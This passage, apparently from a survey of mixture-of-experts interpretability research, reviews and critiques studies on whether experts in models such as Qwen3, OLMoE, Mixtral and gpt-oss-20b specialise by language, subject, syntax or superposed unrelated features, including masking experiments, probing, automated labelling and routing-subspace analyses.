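In a more specific intervention, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that run much more often on English mathematics problems than on general text. For instance, an expert selected for 45% of mathematics tokens and 10% of general ones has a difference of 0.35. They then promoted the experts whose difference exceeded a threshold, in the middle layers only, while the model solved problems in other languages. In Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE, they added half a standard deviation of the router's scores to each chosen expert's score. In gpt-oss-20b, they raised the chosen experts to the top of the ranking.

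Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. For Bengali in Qwen3, the paper's opening figure shows a rise from 77.6% to 82.4%, but its results table gives 79.6% instead of 82.4%. Each language has 250 problems, so the smaller gain is only five problems. The standard error of a single score is about 2.6 percentage points, so the averages are more informative. Eight of the ten languages improved in Qwen3, although Thai fell by 4.4 points.

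Results got worse when the team promoted multilingual experts instead or intervened outside the middle layers, so the gains depended on the choice of experts and layers. This is evidence that the experts the model uses for mathematics in English are also useful for mathematics in Bengali or Russian.

It is less clear that these experts specialise in mathematics. The team found them using the same kind of school word problem that it used in the test, so they may specialise in word problems. The gains in medicine were smaller, at 0.7 to 1.0 points. The team thinks this is probably because the texts used to find the medical experts resembled the test only in subject.

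The team also found no expert that was both multilingual and specialised in mathematics or medicine, and takes this as strong evidence that the model separates language from reasoning. Some of that separation could be due to chance. In Qwen3, the team promoted 22 mathematics experts of the 3,584 experts in the relevant layers. If 100 of those 3,584 were multilingual, two randomly chosen sets of 22 and 100 would share only 0.6 experts on average.

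### Masking a language's own experts

Chen and colleagues carried out the strongest intervention. They prevented Qwen3's router from selecting a language's exclusive experts and tested eight languages on mathematics problems. They did this separately for early, middle and late layers. The last column gives the score for answering in French when the question was in French.

| Layers where the language's own experts were masked | Swahili accuracy | Bengali accuracy | French accuracy | French consistency |
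|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Early | 6.8% | 53.6% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Middle | 48.0% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Late | 20.4% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

Masking a language's experts hurt performance in that language far more than in the others. When the team masked Swahili's early experts, accuracy fell by 48 points in Swahili and by an average of 1.6 points in the other seven languages. Masking early experts often made the model misread the question, while masking late ones tended to make it mix languages in its answer.

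Some of this contrast follows from how the team chose the experts. Other languages rarely use Swahili's exclusive experts, so removing them was unlikely to harm those languages much. A stronger test would mask shared experts that Swahili uses just as often. If that harmed Swahili equally, frequency of use would explain the result just as well as specialisation. The small effect in the middle layers is also ambiguous, because those layers have few exclusive experts to mask.

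The late-layer result is harder to explain by frequency alone. French almost disappeared from the answers, yet accuracy on the French problems rose slightly. The masked experts were necessary for writing in French, but the model could do the mathematics without them. The interventions therefore support a division of labour by language in the outer layers. They give no comparable result for subjects, such as the model losing its medical knowledge but keeping its other abilities when the experts for medicine are masked.

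## The view that experts perform narrow operations on words and syntax

A rival view holds that experts learn narrow operations on words and grammar, such as closing brackets or completing words that begin with certain letters. Its supporters deny that most experts have learned a subject. They can still accept that routing differs between legal texts and novels, since the two use different words and constructions.

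### Early examples

Shazeer and colleagues gave some of the first examples in 2017, from an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in one layer. For each expert, they listed the inputs to which the router gave the highest weights. One expert responded to "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "assume a leadership", where the article introduces the object of a verb. Another mostly responded to words about speed, such as "rapid" and "fastest". The paper shows only three of the 2,048 experts, so we can't tell from it how common such experts were.

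*ST-MoE* (2022) studied a model trained to fill in blanks, with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. It found encoder experts that mostly received punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names or numbers, though it reports that these were selected examples and that many other experts showed no clear pattern. The markers that stood for the blanks also went to a few experts in each encoder layer. Their routing entropy was between 1.2 and 2.2 (using natural logarithms), equivalent to an even spread over 3 to 9 of the 32 experts. In the decoder it was 3.4, equivalent to about 30 experts, and *ST-MoE* found no meaningful specialisation there.

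*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no clear division by topic among Mixtral's experts. In all three layers examined, expert loads were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts, and only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly. Indentation in code, however, always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) points out that this only hinted at syntactic specialisation, which nobody had yet studied systematically across models.

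Mixtral's developers also measured how often neighbouring tokens went to the same experts. The table gives the range over eight kinds of text.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Random selection | 12.5% | 46% |

*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that runs of more than four tokens often go to the same Mixtral expert. This repetition is poor evidence for the syntactic view, because neighbouring words usually differ in grammatical role but share a topic. Experts that specialise by topic would also produce it.

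*OpenMoE* made the most extreme claim, that the router assigns tokens to experts simply by their identity. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it appeared in. One expert tended to receive "have", "has" and "had", and another "can", "will" and "would". The expert that received the most code also tended to receive the equals sign and the line break, which are common in code. These patterns appeared very early in training and hardly changed afterwards, even when the developers cut the share of code in the training data from about 52% to 20%.

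### What later work has revised

Token identity can't be the whole explanation. *OpenMoE* found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find tokens that play a similar part in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One feature responds to "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which suggest doubt about the current approach. The model sends most of these tokens to the same small set of experts. The same word can also take different routes. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the route for "bank" changes when the context changes from a river to a central bank.

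Two of the negative findings in *ST-MoE* do not generalise. *ST-MoE* found no experts for particular languages in a multilingual version of the model. One expert, for example, received both "for" and the French "pour". The paper suggests that this may be because the model balanced load over groups of only a few sequences, each in one language. Chen and colleagues' masking experiments, described in the previous section, have since shown that Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on language-specific experts in its outer layers. *ST-MoE* also found a lack of specialisation in the decoder, but current language models such as OLMoE and Qwen3 consist only of a decoder, and their experts clearly differ.

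Mixtral's lack of specialisation by subject is harder to assess. OLMoE, which has eight times as many experts per layer, shows clearer differences between subjects. But Lasy and colleagues examined a newer model on different parts of the Pile, the text collection Mixtral's developers had used, and found that its routing stayed close to the proportions of the collection as a whole.

Experts may also specialise in syntax partly because the model routes each token separately. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which token-by-token routing often led experts to specialise in shallow syntactic features, while sending a whole sequence to one expert encouraged specialisation by subject.

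### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues developed the fullest modern version of the view. They argue that experts perform narrow tasks, often confined to one kind of text, rather than specialising in subjects or processing individual words. They reason that if each neuron in an expert responds to a single concept, and the router sends the expert only related tokens, the expert as a whole should have a task that people can describe.

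They tested the neurons with k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons can predict whether a token is an example of a concept. (This k is the number of neurons, not the number of experts selected.) They used six mixture-of-experts models, six dense models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and simple properties such as starting with a capital letter. For each concept, they followed four steps:

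1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. For an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it.
2. They compared each neuron's average activation on examples and non-examples, and chose the k neurons with the largest differences.
3. They trained a linear classifier on those k neurons, using three quarters of the tokens.
4. They tested it on the remaining quarter and calculated the F1 score.

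The F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of real examples that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the positive tokens has an F1 score of 0.18. One that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the tokens are positive.

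The team repeated this for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best result for each concept. Single neurons in experts often scored close to the maximum. Single neurons in dense models did worse, but the gap narrowed as k grew, which is consistent with dense models spreading a concept over more neurons. However, the averages are shown on a scale that starts at 0.80, so even single dense neurons predicted many of the concepts fairly well.

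To check that the advantage didn't come from size, the team compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with a similar total parameter count. OLMoE scored higher, although OLMo-7B uses over five times as many parameters for each token. Scores also rose as models selected a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, scored lowest of the mixture-of-experts models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects a sixteenth, scored among the highest. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces superposition, and that the trend towards sparser models may be making them easier to interpret.

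### Whether the comparison is fair

Taking the best result favours models with more networks to choose from. The table shows how many each model has. The last column gives the average number of test tokens per network, assuming the router spreads each concept's tokens evenly.

| Model | Share of experts selected | Candidate networks | Candidate neurons | Test tokens per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
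| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 0.35 million | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million | 313 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 78 |

In this table, the sparser models have more candidate networks and fewer test tokens for each. Fewer tokens make the scores noisier. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.8 percentage points with 1,250 tokens and 3.4 points with 78. The highest of 6,144 noisy scores is likely to be well above that expert's true score, unless the team chose the expert on separate data, which the paper does not mention. Picking the highest score could therefore cause some of the trend with sparsity. The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-7B controls for total parameters but not for this selection effect.

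The router's filtering also raises the experts' scores. Suppose the router sends an expert 450 of the 2,500 punctuation tokens in a sample and 50 of the 2,500 other tokens. Nine tenths of the expert's tokens are then punctuation, and a classifier that always predicted punctuation would score 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't describe rebalancing the examples afterwards.

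They could reply that this filter is part of how the model works. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so an interpreter can use the routing decision and the neuron's activation together. That is a reasonable defence of experts as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that the neurons themselves learned cleaner concepts. A fairer test would give dense models the same advantage by sorting their tokens by hidden state into as many groups as there are experts, then reporting the best neuron in the best group.

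### Writing labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to describe whole experts. They ran 2 million tokens through each model in sequences of 32. They measured an expert's contribution at each token as its routing weight times the length of its output vector, and found the 40 sequences where each expert's contribution peaked highest.

Gemini received 20 of these sequences, with the expert's tokens highlighted, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak. The promoted tokens came from the logit lens, which multiplies an expert's output by the matrix that normally converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gemini then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert. In a separate step, it received the label with 10 more of the expert's top sequences and 10 top sequences from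 other experts in the same layer, and classified each sequence as fitting the label or not.

The team applied this method to about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. For comparison, answering yes to all 20 examples would score 0.67. The team sorted the experts into four main roles, as in these examples.

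| Role | Expert | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Helps to build chemical and biological terms around endings such as "-amine" |
| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Promotes likely continuations after conjunctions, such as "like" in "boots and the like" |
| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes words such as "inventor" in patents and legal documents |
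| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX formulas |

The team describes a loose progression with depth, from building words to syntax, then subject knowledge, then formatting. The examples don't strictly follow this order, since the semantic expert is a quarter of the way through its model and the syntactic one about halfway through.

Some experts have very narrow roles. One in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the terminology of role-playing games. Many of the published labels for OLMoE's last two layers fit the view well, such as those for words beginning with "fl", "sp" and "dis", contractions after personal pronouns, and forms of "to be". But other labels describe subjects, such as religion and the Bible, banking, surgery and family relationships. The labels therefore support a mixture of roles better than an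 account based only on words and syntax.

### How much a label explains

A label can get a high score without describing most of what an expert does. The average OLMoE expert runs on 250,000 tokens in a sample of 2 million, but its label and the test of that label both come from the 40 sequences with the largest peaks. If the expert does one thing at its peaks and several others elsewhere, the test will miss the others. Testing labels on a random sample of the expert's tokens would be stricter. Lasy and colleagues' explanations for OLMoE scored only 0.60 in a different test, in which a language model had to predict when an expert would run.

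Some labels are also too vague to identify an expert. Gemini labelled expert 8 in layer 1 of OLMoE "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers" and expert 28 in the same layer "Mid-word tokens in proper nouns, technical terms, and non-English names". These labels describe the layer more than they describe either expert.

The team examined five labels with unusually low scores and attributed most of the failures to labels that were too narrow. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE predicts ordinary verbs after words such as "to" and "can". Based on a few prominent examples, such as "defeat" and "prevail", Gemini labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. That label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1. Another expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 examples were "i.e.", but it also completed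 file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle" and "Answers". It's less obvious that this expert has a single task that a better label could have captured.

Even a label with a high score can describe the wrong property. Gemini labelled expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE as specialising in Asian and African names and places, and the label had an F1 score of 0.88. On closer inspection, the team concluded that the expert detects fragments common in those names, such as "iy" and "az". The expert promotes fragments that look similar, largely regardless of their meaning.

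### Testing labels on new sentences

The team also checked whether an expert's label predicted its behaviour on new text. They took 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 test cases for each from its label alone. Each case had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

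For each case, they used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each expert in the layer added directly to the target word's score. In most cases, the expert the label described was among the top eight contributors, and often first. As controls, they used test cases written for other experts in the same layer. In 80% of these, the expert did not run.

The 80% figure is weak evidence by itself. If OLMoE selected experts at random, a given expert would be absent from a given token 87.5% of the time. A place in the top eight is also easy to overvalue, because it means only that the expert ran, while the other 56 contributed nothing. The stronger evidence is that the experts ran consistently on text that matched their labels and rarely on the controls, so the labels predict routing to some extent.

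Herbst and colleagues say this confirms that the labels capture the model's causal mechanics. That goes too far, because direct attribution only adds up contributions to the target's score. It leaves out any effect an expert has through later layers, which matters especially for the experts tested in layer 4. It also doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the expert were removed.

### Narrow outputs from ordinary inputs

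The last piece of evidence is the divergence score described earlier, which is 0 when an expert's mix of tokens matches the layer average. The table gives the scores for the tokens that three experts receive and promote, with the vocabulary sorted into 10 or 5,000 clusters of similar tokens.

| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
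|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote a narrow set of output tokens. The role-playing expert often runs on words such as "and" and "into", just before a specialised term is likely to appear. Counting the tokens these experts receive would miss most of what makes them distinctive, because the clusters don't reflect context and the count excludes outputs. The name expert, by contrast, has unusual inputs and less distinctive outputs.

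Across OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rise sharply and are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues argue that subject specialists would have high scores even with 10 clusters, so late experts must have narrower tasks. But their examples of broad clusters are groups of similar word forms, such as word stems and three-digit numbers. Subjects such as economics and computing first appear in their examples at 1,000 clusters, so an economics expert might also have a low score with 10.

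The same pattern could also come from an expert with several unrelated tasks. Suppose there are 10 equally common broad clusters, each divided into 500 equally common fine ones, and an expert promotes one fine cluster from each broad cluster equally often. Its score would be 0 with the 10 broad clusters and about 0.99 with the 5,000 fine ones, although the 10 fine clusters it promotes might have nothing in common.

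Herbst and colleagues accept that some superposition probably remains within experts and may exist between them, and they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They lacked the computing resources to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but expect their findings to hold there. They recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries and checking them with ablations and unfamiliar kinds of text.

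## The view that each expert serves many unrelated features

An expert that completes file paths, web addresses and the word "jungle" may be hard to label because it serves several unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues think this is normal. Under their Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated features. One expert they describe runs on C and C++ preprocessor directives and on spices and herbs. They accept that some experts run often on Spanish text, but expect Spanish to be only a small part of what such an expert does.

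### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Text contains far more narrow topics, constructions and formats than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues call these narrow categories micro-domains. Similar micro-domains could share an expert, so that a medical expert handles anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. They call this division by subject, described earlier, the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis. Alternatively, an expert could handle unrelated micro-domains, such as anatomy and electronic components.

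Lasy and colleagues' main argument for the second arrangement comes from superposition in neurons. A network can store two features in the same neurons with little interference if the features are rarely active at the same time. Suppose an expert stores two features in one neuron, and each is active on 10% of tokens. If the features are anatomy and disease, disease might be active on half of the tokens where anatomy is, and the neuron's value on those tokens would be a mixture of the two. If the features are anatomy and preprocessor directives, the value is almost never a mixture, because the two almost never occur on the same token. Training therefore favours routing dissimilar text to the same expert, which can apply a different transformation to each kind with little interference. They add that balancing load over small batches also favours this kind of routing.

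The interference argument covers only the drawback of placing similar features in one expert. Similar features may also need similar computations, so an expert that handled anatomy and disease together could use the same weights for both. Interference is a reason to expect unrelated features in one expert, but the argument can't establish whether interference outweighs the benefit of shared weights in a real model.

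*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports results from 100 toy models, each with 100 artificial features and 10 experts. With a standard random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one and 152 represented two or more. The experts with exactly two clean features ran on 96% of inputs that contained only those features, compared with about 10% of all inputs. Lasy and colleagues point out that clean representation inside an expert is separate from routing. An expert can keep anatomy and diodes separate in its weights and still serve both. Because the artificial features have no meaning, these models can't show whether the features that share an expert are unrelated in meaning.

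### Finding the features behind a selection

To test the hypothesis on real models, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden states of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Each feature stands in for a micro-domain. They needed to know which features lead the router to select a given expert, so they defined a routing margin for every expert:

mᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) − τᵢ(x)

Here sᵢ is expert i's score and τᵢ is the score it must beat to be selected, which is the k-th highest among the other experts. The margin is positive for selected experts and negative for the rest. In the first section's toy case, the scores were 2, 0.9, 1 and −1, with k = 2. Expert 3 scored 1 and had to beat 0.9, so its margin was 0.1. Expert 2 scored 0.9 and had to beat 1, so its margin was −0.1.

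They then estimated how much each active feature adds to the margin:

contribution of feature f = z_f × (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

where z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction in the hidden state and ∇mᵢ is the gradient of the margin. For expert 3 in the toy case, the gradient is its row of the router's matrix minus expert 2's row, or (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.7) = (1.5, −0.7). Suppose the hidden state (1, 2) consists of one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 1, and another with direction (0, 1) and activation 2. They contribute 1.5 and −1.4, which add up to the margin of 0.1. The router selects expert 3 because of the first feature and despite the second.

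A feature's final score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens routed to that expert, minus the same average on all other tokens. The subtraction removes features that favour the expert on all tokens. Each feature can appear in only one expert's list, usually the one where it scores highest.

### Counting clusters of meaning

For the test, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring features for each expert. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from the passages where it was most active. The researchers converted the explanations into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, sorted the vectors into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

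An expert with one coherent domain should occupy a single cluster, they reasoned, and an expert with 20 unrelated features should occupy close to 20. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Assigning 20 features at random to 50 equal clusters would give

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The experts' features are more alike than randomly selected features but far more varied than features from a single cluster. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation with some remaining thematic coherence.

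However, a count of 1 is too strict a prediction for the rival hypothesis. Both models select an eighth of their experts for each token, so with balanced loads each expert processes about an eighth of all tokens. If the clusters are equally common, even an expert that processed only tokens from neighbouring clusters would cover about six of the 50. The expected counts also depend on the number of clusters, which the team chose with a standard statistical criterion. The table shows the expected counts if an expert's 20 features were drawn evenly from an eighth of the clusters or from all of them.

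| Total clusters | Features from an eighth of the clusters | Features from all clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 16.6 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 19.1 |

With 50 clusters, the observed averages are about halfway between the two columns. This is still evidence against tidy domains, but it is weaker than it would seem if the averages were compared with 1. With 200 clusters, even an expert with a single broad domain would occupy about 14, so a high count alone is little evidence that an expert serves unrelated features.

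The random figure of 16.6 is uncertain too, because it assumes clusters of equal size, and real clusters are rarely equal. If five of the 50 clusters held half the features, a random selection of 20 would occupy only about 13.4 clusters, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison. Shuffling the real features between experts would give a better baseline. The rule that a feature can belong to only one expert may also raise the number of clusters per expert, since two experts with a shared theme have to split its features and fill their lists with weaker ones.

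### How much depends on the autoencoder

The autoencoder that produces the features loses information. In layer 15 of OLMoE, it failed to explain 22% of the variance in the hidden state, compared with under 1% in layer 3. The cluster count for OLMoE comes from layer 15, where its features are least reliable. Dictionary size might also matter, because a larger dictionary can split one concept into many near-duplicates that fall into the same cluster. The gpt-oss-20b autoencoder has four times as many features as the OLMoE one, yet the two cluster counts are nearly equal. This is mildly reassuring, although the models differ in other ways.

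Lasy and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use the autoencoder's features to predict if the router would select an expert. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, its average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier limited to the same number of raw hidden-state values and 0.30 for simple token counts. But in layer 16, where the autoencoder performed worst, the features scored 0.44 and the raw values 0.56. Features from a second autoencoder, which used half as many per token, scored only 0.30 in that layer. A cluster count from layer 16 would therefore be weak evidence of what the router responds to.

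Predictions also improved as the classifier used more features for each token. In layer 20, the score rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. Lasy and colleagues consider this consistent with their hypothesis, but the result would be equally consistent with a medical expert that responds to 128 medical features, so it doesn't favour either account.

### Describing an expert with RouterInterp

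If experts serve many unrelated features, a single short label can't describe one. Lasy and colleagues therefore built RouterInterp, a method that describes an expert feature by feature:

1. For each expert, it selects the 45 features with the highest scores, using the routing margin as above.
2. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router does not select it.
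3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, receives all these passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description. It merges features that show the same pattern and keeps different patterns separate.

A randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, activates on words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", code, mathematics, legal citations, the ends of brand names, and mentions of electronic components such as diodes.

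To score a description, the team gave it to a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 new passages. The router had selected the expert at least once in 15 of them and never in the other 85. The second model judged whether any highlighted word, read in context, matched the description. On a sample of 150 passages, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

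| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert contributes most | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row uses Herbst and colleagues' method. When the language model was shown ordinary passages for which the router selected the expert, the score was 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so grouping the passages by feature does seem to help. RouterInterp's descriptions are still far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, their precision and recall averaged 0.47 and 0.64, which is like finding about 10 of the 15 correct passages and wrongly accepting about 11 of the other 85. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to a description but raised its score by only 0.03.

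### Why other labels score above 0.8

Most of Herbst and colleagues' labels scored above 0.8 in their own test, compared with the scores of 0.38 and 0.31 above. Part of the difference comes from the mix of passages in each test. Herbst and colleagues used 10 passages that fitted the expert and 10 that didn't, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85. Suppose a label accepts 80% of the fitting passages and 20% of the others. With 10 of each, its F1 score is 0.80. With 15 and 85, it accepts 12 fitting passages and 17 others, so its score falls to 0.55 even though it is just as accurate on each kind of passage.

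The two tests also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues tested only what an expert does at its peaks, while Lasy and colleagues tested when the router selects the expert at all, which includes many tokens where it contributes little. Lasy and colleagues also told their scoring model to reject passages that merely shared a word with the description. Under these rules, 19% of the peak-based labels for OLMoE scored zero because they were too narrow.

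An expert could have an accurate label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" and still run mostly on other text. The label would help explain why the model closed a bracket, but it wouldn't explain most of the expert's entries in a routing log. It would describe more of the expert's work if the inputs where the expert contributes most strongly made up a larger share of its total contribution.

### Themed experts in Qwen3

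The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *SAE Interprets MoE*, which trained an autoencoder on a different vector, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so each feature's activation splits exactly into a part from each expert and a constant. If one expert adds 3 to a feature and another adds 1, their shares are 75% and 25%. The method ignores negative parts, averages the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and rescales them to add up to one. An expert "dominates" a feature if its resulting share is at least 20%.

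In layer 30, 62% of the million or so features had exactly one dominant expert. On average, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the total, although the highest routing weight averaged only 23%. GPT-5.5 then read the explanations of up to 2,000 features dominated by each expert. It judged that 86.7% of expert 50's features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The figures for three other experts were 78.6% (front-end web development), 78.1% (geometry) and 59.1% (arithmetic and polynomials). These percentages could not be so high if each expert's features were unrelated.

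Some other experts look more mixed than these four examples. Expert 72 combines algorithms and data structures with exercise and health, and expert 54 combines art with animals. The percentages also count features rather than tokens. Suppose an expert dominates 900 Java features that each occur once in a million tokens and 100 other features that each occur once in 10,000. Java would make up 90% of the expert's features but only about 8% of their activations. A dictionary with a million entries has room for very rare features, such as one for a particular kind of database call in Java, so counting tokens instead could change the percentages noticeably.

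Each finding may be right about its own model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, four times as many as gpt-oss-20b, so fewer micro-domains have to share each one. The autoencoders also differ, since Lasy and colleagues' features come from the hidden state and help explain why the router picks an expert, while the features in *SAE Interprets MoE* describe what the experts add. An expert with varied inputs can still produce a narrow range of outputs, as the LaTeX expert does. Training both kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. *SAE Interprets MoE* acknowledges that its features are imperfect too, because the autoencoder can split one concept into several features or merge one into another.

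*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) presents the Semantic Specialization Index, another measure based on sparse autoencoders. Specialisation on this index rose and fell during training and did not keep increasing as models improved. The paper suggests there may be an optimal level of specialisation. If better models simply had purer experts, one would expect a steadier rise. The superposed view can explain the pattern more easily, because a model that learns more features without gaining experts has to fit more features into each expert.

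### A separate dictionary for each expert

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) asked whether knowing which expert ran makes its output easier to describe. They gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects eight experts, their method uses only those experts' dictionaries and reconstructs each expert's output from up to four features in its dictionary.

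They compared this with three alternatives. Two used one dictionary for whichever expert was a token's first choice, another for whichever was its second, and so on. The third kept 128 dictionaries but shuffled which expert used which for every sequence of text. The table shows the share of variance explained, both when the dictionaries received the expert's output and when they predicted it from the layer's input.

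| Dictionary chosen by | Features considered per token | From the output | From the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, large dictionaries | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, small dictionaries | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Scrambled expert | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

An expert's outputs therefore have a stable structure that other experts' outputs don't share. Some of this structure follows from the architecture. Each expert computes its output from 704 internal numbers, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. A dictionary that is always used for the same expert can learn to use only those dimensions, even if the expert has no specialised role. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the advantage this explains.

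The comparison with scrambled experts is also the most favourable of the three. Against the large dictionaries chosen by rank, the advantage in reconstructing outputs is only 0.038 (calculated before rounding). All the results come from a single layer after a short training run of 10 million tokens, and the evaluation text had already been used to develop the method. The experiments also did not test whether people can interpret the features. An expert that handled only Java and an expert that handled both herbs and preprocessor directives could each benefit from its own dictionary, so the result is compatible with either hypothesis. Explaining the features in each dictionary and counting their themes would be a more direct test.

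### What the router reads and what it ignores

If single experts respond to too many unrelated features to interpret, combinations of experts might be clearer. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the sequence of experts a token passes through has a meaning that no single expert has.

Because the router is a single matrix, it responds only to certain directions in the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2, 5) and every row of the router's matrix has a zero in the third place. The third number can't affect the scores. The state then splits into a visible part, (1, 2, 0), and a blind part, (0, 0, 5). In a real model the directions don't line up so neatly, and Ye and colleagues find them with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of extracting the independent directions that a matrix uses. If the columns of V are the directions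 that the router responds to, then

visible part = VVᵀx

blind part = x − VVᵀx

The visible part has at most as many dimensions as there are experts, which is 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. The selected experts receive both parts.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each part in six models. The visible part predicted a layer's own top expert about 99% of the time, as expected. It predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for the blind part. They infer that experts turn information from the blind part into the signal that the next router uses, so each layer sorts tokens by different properties. Random guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1% to 3% of the time, so they overstate the result when they describe the visible part as containing almost no information about the next choice.

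They also found that a token's language, identity and position were mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This fits Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that routing in those layers is similar across languages. But the blind part has many more dimensions, which alone gives a classifier more information. It would be fairer to compare the visible part with a random set of directions of the same size.

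### Paths through several layers

In the clearest illustration, Ye and colleagues had language models write text with colons in three roles: before a type in Python code, before a list or explanation, and between the hours and minutes of a time. They plotted the top expert in each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers for 500 of these colons. The three uses took visibly different paths through the experts, although the token was identical.

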